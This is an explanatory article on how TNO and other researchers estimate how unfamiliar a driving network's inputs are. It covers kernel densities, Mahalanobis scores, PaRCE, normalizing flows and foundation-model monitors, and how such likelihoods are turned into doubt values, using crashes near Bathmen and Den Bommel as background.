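# How doubt about a learned perception component is computed and used in driving decisions

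## Why a driving system needs to doubt its own neural networks

Automated vehicles use neural networks, programs that learn a task from recorded examples, to recognise objects and predict how other road users will move. A network returns an answer even when the input is unlike anything in its training data, and the answer doesn't reliably show that the situation is new. One remedy is to estimate separately how familiar the current data are and convert that estimate into a number from 0 to 1, called doubt. The higher the doubt, the less the rest of the system should rely on the network. *A hybrid-ai approach for competence assessment of automated driving functions* (2021), by Paardekooper, Comi and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch institute for applied research, put the idea in this form. It uses a network that predicts cut-ins, when another vehicle merges into the lane ahead of the automated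 one.

### The accident near Bathmen

The researchers took their test case from a motorway crash. On 11 April 2017, a Tesla Model S was overtaking a row of trucks on the A1 near the Dutch village of Bathmen, where the road has two lanes in each direction. The driver had set Autopilot to 150 km/h. Autopilot combines automatic steering with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead. While the driver was glancing in the mirror, one of the trucks swerved left into the Tesla's lane to make room for another truck joining the motorway. The Tesla slowed only to about 128 km/h before it ran under the back of the trailer, which was moving at 98 km/h. The truck dragged the car for several hundred metres, but nobody was hurt.

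This account comes from the Dutch Safety Board's *Who is in control?* (2019). According to Tesla, the cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead and begun to brake. The board could not find out why it did not brake harder. Tesla also said that this version of its emergency braking and warning system worked well for vehicles straight ahead but could not yet detect lane-changing vehicles in time. Euro NCAP, which publishes car safety ratings, found a similar weakness when it tested driver assistance in ten makes. The cruise control of every make had trouble anticipating merging traffic because the systems recognised other vehicles only from directly behind.

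None of this makes Bathmen a proven case of a neural network failing on unfamiliar data. The board does not blame a network, and by its account the braking and warning systems worked as designed. What the crash does show clearly is how the stages of automated driving depend on one another. TNO, the University of Amsterdam and the research institute CWI chose it as their shared scenario six days after the board's report came out. Paardekooper, Visser and Pauwels (2020), in *Meaningful Control of Autonomous Systems*, divide the task into sensing, thinking and acting. At Bathmen the car sensed the truck's lane change late. A system that took in the whole traffic situation, including the truck on the entry lane, might have predicted the swerve before it began. The decision to brake hard came too late as well. (Their report calls the row of trucks a platoon, a word that often means trucks linked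 electronically; the Onderzoeksraad describes only trucks driving one behind another.)

Each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input, so later stages use an early mistake as if it were correct. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an imagined junction. An oncoming car is about to turn across the automated vehicle's path, and the perception component misses both the car's indicator and its position in the turning lane. If that component passes on only the label "going straight", the prediction component has no basis for predicting a turn and the decision component has no basis for slowing down. If it passes on probabilities instead, such as 70% straight and 30% turning, the decision component can still account for a possible turn and brake.

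McAllister and colleagues also cite the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla in Florida, in which they say a perception component mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the error carried through to motion planning. The Onderzoeksraad, summarising the American investigation, attributes the crash to systems that could not reliably identify crossing traffic and an emergency brake that was not built to detect it. The two accounts are compatible, but only McAllister and colleagues describe a misclassification.

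Their remedy was to build every component in the chain with Bayesian deep learning, in which a network uses many plausible settings of its internal weights and the spread of the resulting answers indicates its uncertainty. The drawback is that engineers must alter the network itself, in training or in operation, and that each answer takes considerably more computing time. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the whole family of methods in *What Did I Learn?*, a later TNO study. The 2021 system leaves the network unchanged and adds a separate estimator.

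### What makes data unfamiliar

A network's training distribution is the range of situations in its training examples and how often each occurs. This distribution can be lopsided. Braat and colleagues counted road situations in 179,144 snapshots of driving in Singapore from a public dataset. The recording vehicle was on a straight road in 116,838 snapshots and on a roundabout in 287, so a trajectory planner trained on this data gets about 400 examples of straight roads for every example of a roundabout.

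For quantities such as speed, a density measures how common a value is in the training data. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 vehicles and 2,000 of them travelled at between 84 and 86 km/h. That is a share of 0.2 over a width of 2 km/h, or a density of 0.1 per km/h. If only two vehicles travelled at between 38 and 42 km/h, the density there is 0.00005 per km/h. The in-distribution likelihood of a new observation is the density at the observed value, so a truck travelling at 40 km/h has a likelihood 2,000 times lower than one travelling at 85 km/h. The lower likelihood means that the truck's speed is less common in the training set, but it doesn't indicate whether the truck is dangerous.

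Data unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. A crash two weeks before the one at Bathmen may have involved such data. A Volvo truck on the A29 near Den Bommel drove at 83 km/h, without braking, into a stationary low-loader carrying a bulldozer, and the Volvo's driver died. Volvo's engineers told the Onderzoeksraad that the truck's camera system had most likely not recognised the low-loader. The system identified vehicles by their shape and the position of their axle and wheels, and a flatbed carrying a bulldozer looks unlike most vehicles. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the sudden loss of power left no data on the emergency brake and the board could not establish whether it was switched on.

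An input can be unfamiliar to a network in several ways. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of methods for catching perception errors while a system runs, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) distinguish an object the network has no category for, such as a dog crossing the road, from a known object in an odd state, such as an overturned truck. Fog or a faulty camera sensor is a third case, in which the scene may be ordinary and only the image has changed. They also warn against equating unfamiliar with unsafe. A network may handle a strange scene correctly or fail on a familiar one. At the time of their survey, the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard test collection, still got about 9% of pictures wrong, even though the test pictures were presumed to come from the same distribution as its training data.

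Some uncertainty comes from noise in the observation itself rather than from missing experience. McAllister and colleagues give the example of an over-exposed photograph. More training data will not bring back detail that the camera never captured. It does reduce uncertainty from missing experience, since a network trained without motorcycles can learn from recordings of them. The difference matters because a likelihood mainly tracks missing experience. If the training set contains plenty of over-exposed images, a new one can have a high likelihood and still be nearly useless as evidence of what is on the road.

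### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

A classifier usually attaches a score to its answer, for example "cut-in, 90%". The vehicle could simply distrust low scores if the scores were well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of a hundred vehicles that each get a score of 90%, about ninety should cut in. Engineers can check this on recordings kept out of training and rescale the scores until they fit, but the check only covers roads like those in the recordings. On a motorway with short entry lanes and heavy truck traffic, perhaps only sixty of a hundred vehicles scored at 90% would cut in.

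Far from the training data the problem gets worse, and Ferreira and colleagues list this overconfidence among the basic obstacles to using networks where safety is at stake. The arithmetic of a very small network shows one way it arises. Let its only input be v, the sideways speed of a neighbouring vehicle in metres per second, and let it compute the probability of a cut-in as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 4 × (v − 0.5).

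At 0.5 m/s the network outputs p = 50%. At 1 m/s, z is 2 and p is 88%. Suppose that no vehicle in the training data moved sideways faster than 1.2 m/s and that a new one appears to be moving sideways at 3 m/s. Then z is 10 and p is 99.995%. The network is more confident about this speed than about any in its training data, because 3 m/s is further from the dividing line at 0.5 m/s. Many larger networks behave similarly, since they too extend roughly straight lines beyond their data. Training does not prevent this, because it penalises wrong answers only on the recorded examples.

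That 99.995% might be correct, since the vehicle could be a truck swerving to avoid another, as at Bathmen. It could also result from a tracking error, in which the software confused two vehicles and computed a sideways speed that neither had. The network's output is identical in both cases. A probability density fitted to the training speeds would be close to zero at 3 m/s, which would give the rest of the system a reason for caution that the confidence score doesn't provide.

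A classifier with several categories normally assigns them probabilities that add up to 100%, even when an object belongs to none of them. If a network has categories for cars, trucks and pedestrians but none for dogs, it can assign most of the probability to "pedestrian" when a dog crosses the road, even if the dog resembles a pedestrian only slightly more than it resembles a car or truck.

### Inputs, internal features and outputs

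A likelihood is always computed for a particular set of numbers, and those numbers can come from three places in a network. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues sorts external monitors, which work independently of the network, in a similar way.

An estimator can check the network's inputs, as in the example of sideways speed. This requires no access to the inside of the network, but it will also flag oddities that make no difference to the answer. An estimator can instead check the internal features, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes. These are closer to what the network uses, but they may hide the problem, because a network that has learned to ignore some property of a vehicle can map a strange vehicle and an ordinary one to nearly the same numbers. A third option is to check how often the network produced similar outputs on its training data. This would catch a sudden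 run of cut-in predictions for every vehicle in sight, but not a single confident prediction for a bizarre input, since confident predictions are common.

Paardekooper and colleagues describe a component of the TNO system that measures how unusual a classifier's inputs are. It holds a separate density for each input feature in the training set, where a feature is an observed property of another vehicle, such as its speed or acceleration. It uses these densities to compute the likelihood of the data now entering the network, and the system attaches the resulting doubt to the network's prediction. Because this doubt reflects the likelihood of the inputs and not of the outputs, it can stay low when the network makes a wrong prediction from ordinary inputs.

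The choice of input also limits which failures the doubt estimate can catch. The network predicts intentions from data on vehicles that other software has already detected and tracked, so it counts as perception only in a broad sense, and in the chain from Bathmen it belongs to thinking more than to sensing. If a camera misses a low-loader carrying a bulldozer, the estimator has no tracked vehicle whose speed could look improbable. Catching that failure would require a separate check on the camera's network.

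The system treats a low likelihood for the inputs as high doubt about the prediction. A reasoner, which applies explicit rules, combines this doubt with information about the road layout, visibility, and which vehicles and lanes matter most to safety at that moment. It uses them to estimate the network's competence, meaning how reliable the network is in the present situation. The system then projects that estimate two seconds ahead. If the forecast falls too low, the system hands control to the human driver or to a backup safety system.

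## Estimating how likely the current data are under the training data

Counting the training vehicles that drove between 84 and 86 km/h gives a rough density for speed, but the result depends on where each range begins and ends. A range with no training vehicles also gets a density of zero, even if the ranges on either side contain many. Kernel density estimation avoids both problems by placing a small, smooth bump over every training value and adding up the bumps. The system in *A hybrid-ai approach for competence assessment of automated driving functions* uses this method to measure how familiar the data on a vehicle are.

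### Kernel density estimation

For n training values x₁ to xₙ, the estimated density at a new value x is

p(x) = (1 / (n × h)) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h).

K is the kernel, which sets the shape of each bump. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(u) = e^(−u²/2) / √(2π), a bell curve with a height of 0.399 at its centre. The bandwidth h sets the width of each bump. The Gaussian kernel drops to 0.242 one bandwidth away from a training value and to 0.054 two bandwidths away. Dividing by n × h makes the total area under the curve 1.

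Suppose a training set holds five accelerations: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s². The bandwidth is 0.5 m/s². A new vehicle at a steady speed has an acceleration of 0, which matches one training value exactly, lies one bandwidth from two others and two bandwidths from the remaining two. The kernel values add up to 0.399 + 2 × 0.242 + 2 × 0.054 = 0.991, and dividing by 5 × 0.5 gives a density of 0.396. At 1 m/s² the density is only 0.280, although that value occurs in the training set as often as 0 does, because all the other training values lie on one side of it. At 2 m/s² the nearest training value is two bandwidths away and the density falls to 0.023, about a seventeenth of the density at 0.

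The density estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth. With h = 0.1 the bumps hardly overlap. The density is 0.798 at 0 but only 0.070 at 0.25 m/s², so an ordinary acceleration looks suspicious because it falls between two recorded ones. With h = 2 the density is 0.188 at 0 and still 0.121 at 2 m/s², so an acceleration twice as high as any in the training set looks fairly normal. A widely used rule of thumb multiplies the standard deviation of the training values by 1.06 and divides by the fifth root of n, which gives 0.61 here. The rule assumes that the data form a single hump, so it smooths too much for motorway speeds, where trucks and cars form separate humps. Engineers can instead hold back some of the training values and pick the bandwidth that gives those values the highest likelihood.

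The density estimate does not help distinguish between values that are far from the training data. A vehicle braking at 8 m/s² would be 14 bandwidths from the nearest of the five training values, and its estimated density would be practically zero, as would the density for a faulty reading of 80 m/s². Emergency braking is rare in recordings of normal traffic, so an estimator fitted to those recordings cannot be used to distinguish it from a sensor fault.

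The value of a density also depends on the unit of measurement. A density of 0.396 per m/s² becomes 0.11 if the same accelerations are in km/h per second, so raw densities for different features are not comparable. The TNO system normalises the likelihood before converting it into a doubt.

### One density per feature or one for all features

Separate densities for each feature, as in the TNO system, need little computation, because software can compute each one-dimensional curve once and store it as a table. An engineer can also plot each curve, as the TNO researchers did for acceleration, and see which feature caused a drop in likelihood. This makes simple faults easy to spot. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of software that assumes Celsius in a system that works in Fahrenheit. The software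 would read the temperature on a mild day as 68 degrees, where any density fitted to air temperatures in Celsius would be close to zero.

Estimating a joint density, which covers all features at once, takes far more data than estimating the density of a single feature. If each feature's range is divided into ten parts, one feature has 10 cells and six features have a million. A training set of 10,000 vehicles would leave at least 99% of those million cells empty.

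Separate densities miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, speed and following distance rise together because drivers leave more room when they go faster. Suppose that speeds in the training set average 85 km/h with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, that distances average 45 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, that both follow bell curves, and that the correlation between them is 0.9. Two new vehicles are driving at 100 km/h, one 60 m behind the vehicle ahead and the other only 30 m behind. Both distances are 1.5 standard deviations from the average, so the two vehicles get the same densities for speed and for distance. Multiplying the two densities gives each vehicle about a tenth of the highest possible value, which is too high to flag either one as unusual.

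A joint density separates them. For correlated bell curves, the likelihood depends on the Mahalanobis distance d, which measures how many standard deviations an observation lies from the average after correcting for correlation. This distance is 1.5 for the vehicle with 60 m of room and 6.7 for the tailgating vehicle. Since the density falls as e^(−d²/2), the tailgater is about 1.8 billion times less likely. A driver who follows this closely may well be about to change lanes, so the blind spot is relevant to predicting cut-ins.

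Engineers can detect an unusual combination of values without a joint density by adding a feature that captures it, but only if they have anticipated that combination. In this example, the time gap would be enough, since 30 m at 100 km/h is 1.1 seconds and the average vehicle leaves 1.9 seconds.

### Gaussian densities on a network's features

A camera image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels contains about 6.3 million numbers. A separate density for each pixel would show only whether the colour at that spot is unusual, and no training set is large enough for a kernel estimate over all pixels together. Most methods therefore first pass the image through a neural network and use its internal features, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. The same steps work for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, if the network accepts lidar data, but the experiments described below all used images.

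Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, describe a Gaussian version for image classifiers. The method models the training images of each class as a bell-shaped cloud in feature space, with an average feature vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. For a new image with feature vector f, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class:

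d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

A logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability, turns these distances into the probability that the image comes from the training distribution. The method then multiplies that probability by the chance that the predicted class is right if the image is familiar. If the classifier would be right 95% of the time on familiar images and this image has a 20% chance of being familiar, the score is 0.19. This score is a lower bound on the chance of a correct answer, since the classifier can also be right about an unfamiliar image.

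Fitting a single Gaussian to each class can work badly. If the training set contains trucks seen from behind and from the side, the average of the two groups may be a point in feature space where no truck lies, yet the method would assign a high likelihood to an image there. A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of several Gaussians, fits such data better.

### Reconstruction error: PaRCE

Another way to estimate familiarity is to check how well a network can rebuild an image. *PaRCE* (probabilistic and reconstruction-based competency estimation), by Pohland and Tomlin (2024), trains an autoencoder on the same images as the classifier. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Its compressing half has the same architecture as the classifier, so the two are likely to pick up similar features. The autoencoder learns to rebuild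 what is common in the training set and tends to do badly on anything else.

The difference between the original and the rebuilt image is the reconstruction loss, ℓ. On images kept out of training, the method measures the average loss μ and the standard deviation σ for each class. It then estimates the probability that a new image of that class is in-distribution as

1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ)/σ − z),

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a. Suppose that μ is 0.10, σ is 0.02 and z is 1. An image with an average loss of 0.10 gets a probability of practically 1. At a loss of 0.22, slightly more than twice the average, the probability is 0.5, and at 0.26 it is 0.02. The method averages these values over all classes, weighted by the classifier's own probabilities, and multiplies the result by the classifier's highest class probability.

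Pohland and Tomlin choose the constant z so that the average score on familiar images kept out of training is as close as possible to the classifier's accuracy on them. If the classifier is right on 96% of these images, the target average is 0.96. Choosing z this way requires no examples of unfamiliar images.

They tested the method on three image collections. In the first, a classifier trained on an empty lunar landscape was tested on scenes from an inhabited moon. In the second, a classifier trained on German speed-limit signs of 30 km/h and above was tested on 20 km/h signs. In the third, a classifier trained on the woods and lawns of a park was tested on the area around its pavilion. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a correctly classified familiar image gets a higher score than an unfamiliar one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.50.

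| Score | Moon | Speed-limit signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest class probability | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| PaRCE | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

PaRCE comes first or joint first throughout the comparison. But on the speed-limit signs, the only road data, it does no better than the classifier's own confidence score. A likely reason is that a 20 km/h sign differs from a 30 km/h sign by one digit, so an autoencoder that has seen many signs can rebuild it quite well.

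The distance scores also performed poorly on the signs. Pohland and Tomlin altered familiar images by changing their brightness, contrast, colour saturation, pixelation or noise, and sorted the alterations by how much they hurt the classifier. A useful score should rate the harmless alterations as more familiar than the harmful ones. On the signs, PaRCE did so with an AUROC of 0.87. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores reached only 0.31 and 0.23, well below chance, because they usually rated the harmful alterations as more familiar.

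A regional version of PaRCE cuts the image into segments, hides one segment at a time and measures how well a network can fill it in. This produces a map of the unfamiliar parts of the scene. The method worked well on the moon images but poorly in the park, where the segmentation algorithm often divided the scene oddly.

### Normalizing flows, and why raw likelihood fails on images

A normalizing flow estimates a joint density without assuming that the data form Gaussian clouds. It learns a reversible function g that transforms the training data until they follow a standard bell curve in every dimension. The density of a new observation f is then

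p(f) = N(g(f)) × |det J|,

where N is the density of the standard bell curve and the determinant of J, the matrix of g's derivatives, corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. For speeds with an average of 85 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h, g(v) = (v − 85)/10 would be enough. It maps 85 km/h to 0, where the standard bell curve has a height of 0.399. Because g squeezes distances by a factor of 10, the density of the original speed is 0.0399 per km/h.

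For real data, a flow stacks many layers. A popular type of layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. It leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with x₂ × e^(s(x₁)) + t(x₁), where s and t are neural networks. This step is easy to reverse because x₁ is still available for recomputing s and t. The correction factor is also easy to compute because its logarithm is the sum of the values of s.

Flows can handle thousands of dimensions, so researchers tried fitting them directly to pixels. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that the resulting likelihoods could not identify the training set or inputs like it (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). In their best-known case, a model fitted to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. They also showed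 mathematically that, for a simplified type of flow, this would happen whatever parameter values training produced.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. An image in these collections has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A simple model rescales these numbers so that the training images have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fits an independent bell curve to each. Foreign images with the same average but half the standard deviation, meaning less contrast, have values closer to the peak of each bell curve. This raises the logarithm of the likelihood by an average of 0.375 per number, or 1,152 over the whole image. The foreign images are therefore about e^1152 times as likely as the training images, although the training data contained nothing like them.

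Real flows are more elaborate, but Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the models they tested also seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than the content of the images. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that the effect is especially strong when the training images are more complex than the foreign ones, and that partly trained flows mostly detect foreign images better than fully trained ones. A better fit to the training data can therefore make detection worse. Fog lowers contrast and hides detail, so a density fitted to the pixels of clear-weather images could assign a higher likelihood to a foggy road than to a clear one.

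The TNO system is much less exposed to this problem because its inputs are a few measured quantities. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that the effect is rare in tabular data, meaning data that fit in a table with one column per feature. The calculation above supports this. With six numbers instead of 3,072, halving the standard deviation raises the logarithm of the likelihood by only 2.25, which multiplies the likelihood by roughly 9.

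### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

Typicality tests and likelihood ratios, both proposed in 2019, are the main attempts to make likelihood work on images. A typicality test flags an observation if its likelihood is too far below or above the value that training images usually get. In the example with 3,072 numbers, half the squared distance from the centre averages 1,536 for training images, with a standard deviation of 39. For the low-contrast images it averages 384, so the test easily flags them as too close to the centre to be typical.

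The test fails when a foreign image has an ordinary likelihood. For example, an image with low contrast in one half and high contrast in the other can still come out at about 1,536. Averaging over a batch of images makes the test more sensitive because the average fluctuates less than single values. However, successive frames from a vehicle's camera are nearly identical, so ten of them hold much less information than ten independent images, and waiting for more varied frames delays the test.

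A likelihood ratio compares a model trained on the original images with a second model trained to capture mainly the background, for example by using training images partly scrambled with noise. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the first's cancels much of what depends only on smoothness or contrast. Suppose a familiar photograph gets −3,000 from the main model and −3,100 from the background model, while an unfamiliar image of a house number gets −2,000 and −2,010. The house number has the higher raw likelihood, but the photograph has the higher ratio score, 100 against 10, so the ratio correctly ranks the photograph as closer to the training data. The result depends on the background model, and its designers must decide in advance what counts as background.

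*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises both repairs, along with related ones such as corrections for image complexity. They all reduce the model's response to one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood and discard the rest of what the model has computed. The paper's own method keeps the responses from every part of the model, but it evaluates batches of data rather than single inputs, which limits its use in a vehicle that has to react to one scene.

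Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood itself is sound and that its failures come from properties of pixel data. They used a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into data step by step, to compute likelihoods for the features of pretrained networks instead of for pixels. On these features, plain likelihood performed about as well as the best existing methods. Nalisnick and colleagues had suspected that likelihood has a basic limitation in high dimensions. Feature vectors often have hundreds of dimensions or more, so if Ding and colleagues are right, high dimensionality alone cannot explain the failures.

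### Densities on the features of pretrained vision models

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested this approach on road scenes. They used four vision foundation models (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO), which are networks that others have trained on very large and varied image collections, to convert each image into a vector of between 512 and 1,536 numbers. Computing these vectors does not involve the perception networks being monitored, so a manufacturer could add such a monitor to a perception network whose internals are secret.

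The monitor was fitted to the training images of Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes, and five ways of scoring a new image were compared. The first averages the angles between the new image's feature vector and those of all the training images. The second measures the angle between that vector and the average training vector. The third, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the training data. The other two are a Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow.

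The unfamiliar images differed from Cityscapes in two ways. Some contained new objects, which Keser and colleagues call a semantic shift. The objects were either real road hazards from the Lost and Found dataset or artificial ones that an image generator had added to Cityscapes scenes. In other images, the weather, light or lens had changed. This is a covariate shift, which Hodge and colleagues define as a change in how often different inputs occur while the correct answer for each input stays the same.

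The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass, so lower is better. It covers the largest ResNet-based CLIP network and the larger of two Grounding DINO networks.

| Unfamiliar images | CLIP, mixture | CLIP, flow | Grounding DINO, mixture | Grounding DINO, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road hazards | 23 | 37 | 32 | 16 |
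| Artificial objects | 53 | 43 | 58 | 2 |
| Light artificial fog | 76 | 67 | 79 | 36 |
| Dense artificial fog | 26 | 21 | 17 | 0 |
| Artificial lens flare | 62 | 47 | 26 | 5 |
| Artificial rain, with drops on the lens | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Real fog | 6 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Real night | 13 | 23 | 10 | 2 |
| Real rain | 26 | 22 | 60 | 35 |
| Real snow | 5 | 3 | 24 | 4 |

Grounding DINO with a flow is the strongest combination overall, but it still fails to flag 36% of images with light fog and 35% of real rain images, in which the rain is in the scene. It flags every image with artificial rain, which puts drops on the lens and changes the whole picture. CLIP does better in real rain and fog, so no single combination is best in every condition, and a manufacturer has to choose one before knowing which conditions will cause trouble. Keser and colleagues picked the networks they report by their results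 on these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat better than a manufacturer could expect on a new kind of shift.

Keser and colleagues also tested seven existing detection methods that rely on the internals of a perception network. On Lost and Found, the best of these, GradNorm, reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.95 for Grounding DINO with a flow. Part of the gap comes from the network that supplies the features. When they used a small CLIP network of the same general design as the one behind the existing methods, density scores still performed better on new objects, but GradNorm was clearly better on dense fog, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with at most 0.86 for the density scores.

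The quality of the features matters at least as much as the density. The larger Grounding DINO network uses the Swin architecture. With a Swin network trained only on ImageNet, the same type of flow passed 53% of the images with artificial objects, compared with 2% for Grounding DINO. Autoencoders trained on Cityscapes did worse still. In the preprint's supplement, Keser and colleagues report AUROC values between 0.42 and 0.77 for densities on autoencoder features in the Lost and Found test, depending on the size of the feature vector and the scoring method. An unfair advantage from having test images in a foundation model's training data does not seem to explain the results, because DINOv2, the only one of the four whose training data included Cityscapes, was among the weakest.

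Images that combined new objects with new surroundings were the easiest to detect. Both CLIP networks in the comparison flagged every image in a collection of Indian street scenes. A yes-or-no alarm is of little use when it flags every image. The likelihoods still partly indicated which images were harder, since a network that labels every pixel did better on the Indian images that most resembled Cityscapes.

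### Computing cost

Kernel estimates on a few features take very little computation. Even without stored tables, comparing a vehicle's ten features with those of 10,000 training vehicles takes 100,000 evaluations of a simple formula. With images, computing the features can take most of the time. Keser and colleagues measured this step on full-size Cityscapes images with an Nvidia A40, a graphics card for servers. The smallest CLIP network processed about 64 images per second, the largest ResNet version about 31, and the Grounding DINO network in the table about 16. A car at 100 km/h travels 1.7 metres in the 61 milliseconds that Grounding DINO takes to process one image.

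These rates exclude the density calculation. Averaging the similarity to every training image takes longer as the training set grows, and Keser and colleagues consider it too slow to use on the road. The other four methods compare the new image with a model fitted beforehand. Keser and colleagues suggest saving time by checking only every few frames or shrinking the images, but their accuracy figures do not cover either shortcut.

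PaRCE took between 0.023 and 0.093 seconds per image on the three collections, compared with 0.07 to 0.89 seconds for Mahalanobis scores and 0.0001 seconds for reading off the classifier's own confidence. Maps of unfamiliar regions take longer to compute. When Pohland and Tomlin used PaRCE to steer a simulated lunar vehicle in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), the overall score took 0.03 seconds and the map took 0.418 seconds. The map's delay may be acceptable for a rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, which would move about 33 centimetres during the computation, but a car at 100 km/h would travel nearly 12 metres.

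## Converting a likelihood into a doubt value

In the example with five training vehicles, the density estimate gives an acceleration of 1 m/s² a likelihood of 0.280 per m/s². This figure is of little use to a reasoner until it is converted into a doubt value that the reasoner can compare with its doubts about other things, such as the vehicle's speed or distance.

### What the conversion has to achieve

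Doubt should fall as the likelihood rises, stay between 0 and 1, and not depend on the unit of measurement. A given doubt value should also mean the same thing for every feature. Otherwise, a reasoner that treats a doubt of 0.8 about speed like a doubt of 0.8 about acceleration will trust one of them too much.

Raw densities fail the last two requirements. They change with the unit, and the same density can correspond to a common value of one feature and an unusual value of another. If speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, the most common speed has a density of only 0.04 per km/h. In the acceleration example, the density falls to 0.04 per m/s² only at about 1.86 m/s², almost twice the highest acceleration in the training set.

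Changing a feature's unit multiplies all its densities by the same factor, so the observations keep their order from most to least familiar. Other changes of measurement can reverse that order. Suppose that in city traffic the distance to the vehicle ahead has a density of 0.010 per metre at 10 m and 0.004 per metre at 60 m, which makes 60 m the less familiar distance. If an engineer records the natural logarithm of the distance instead, each density is multiplied by the distance, giving 0.10 at 10 m and 0.24 at 60 m. The less familiar distance is now 10 m.

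Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this happens even when the density model is perfect, and that a suitable transformation can make every observation equally likely. The problem affects all the mappings below because each starts from a density. Designers therefore have to decide which way of measuring a feature suits the task before they fit anything.

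### Dividing by the peak

The simplest mapping divides the density by its highest value, p_max, and subtracts the result from 1:

doubt(x) = 1 − p(x) / p_max.

Dividing the density by its peak cancels the units. The density of the accelerations peaks at 0 m/s², where it is 0.396, so a vehicle at a steady speed gets a doubt of 0. At 1 m/s² the doubt is 1 − 0.280/0.396 = 0.29, and at 2 m/s² it is 1 − 0.023/0.396 = 0.94. The slides for *A hybrid-ai approach for competence assessment of automated driving functions* mention a "normalized likelihood" without specifying the normalisation. Division by the peak is one simple possibility.

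A value that occurs in the training set can get a doubt as high as 0.29 because the mapping compares every value with the most common one, so any less common value gets some doubt. If a feature follows a bell curve, the average doubt on familiar data is also 0.29, and 24% of familiar values get a doubt above 0.5. If a feature's values are spread evenly over their range, they all get a doubt of 0. The same doubt can therefore mean different things for different features.

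The mapping assigns especially high doubt to groups whose values vary widely. Suppose half the vehicles on a motorway are trucks with an average speed of 85 km/h and a standard deviation of 3 km/h, and the other half are cars with an average of 115 km/h and a standard deviation of 12 km/h. Truck speeds cluster more tightly, so the density reaches 0.067 per km/h near 85 km/h but only 0.017 at 115 km/h. As a result, even a car travelling at the most common speed for cars gets a doubt of 0.75.

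### Ranking against held-out data

A rank does not depend on the height of the peak. Engineers set aside a calibration set of n familiar observations that they did not use to fit the density. They then count how many of these have a likelihood as low as that of the new observation or lower. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the formula

u(x) = (1 + number of calibration observations with p(xᵢ) ≤ p(x)) / (n + 1).

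The result is called a conformal p-value, and 1 − u(x) can serve as the doubt. Suppose the calibration set holds 19 vehicles, four of which were speeding up or slowing down at 1 m/s² or more. The density falls steadily on both sides of 0, so these four have the lowest likelihoods. For a new vehicle accelerating at 1 m/s², u is (1 + 4)/20 = 0.25 and the doubt is 0.75. For a vehicle at a steady speed, u is 1 and the doubt is 0. For a vehicle accelerating at 2 m/s², a higher value than any in the calibration set, u is 1/20 = 0.05 and the doubt is 0.95.

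The rank thus gives 1 m/s² an even higher doubt than division by the peak does. A doubt of 0.75 only means that roughly a quarter of familiar vehicles look at least this unusual. On familiar data, rank-based doubts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of ordinary vehicles get a doubt above 0.5. A designer who wants low doubts for ordinary vehicles can stretch the scale, for example with doubt = max(0, 1 − u/0.10). This formula gives a doubt of 0 at 1 m/s² and 0.5 at 2 m/s².

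The calibration set has to be separate from the training set because every training value raises the density at its own position. The density at 1 m/s² is 0.280, and 0.160 of that comes from the bump over the one training vehicle with that acceleration. An estimate from the other four vehicles gives only 0.150. If engineers ranked new vehicles against the training set, ordinary vehicles would look more unusual than they are.

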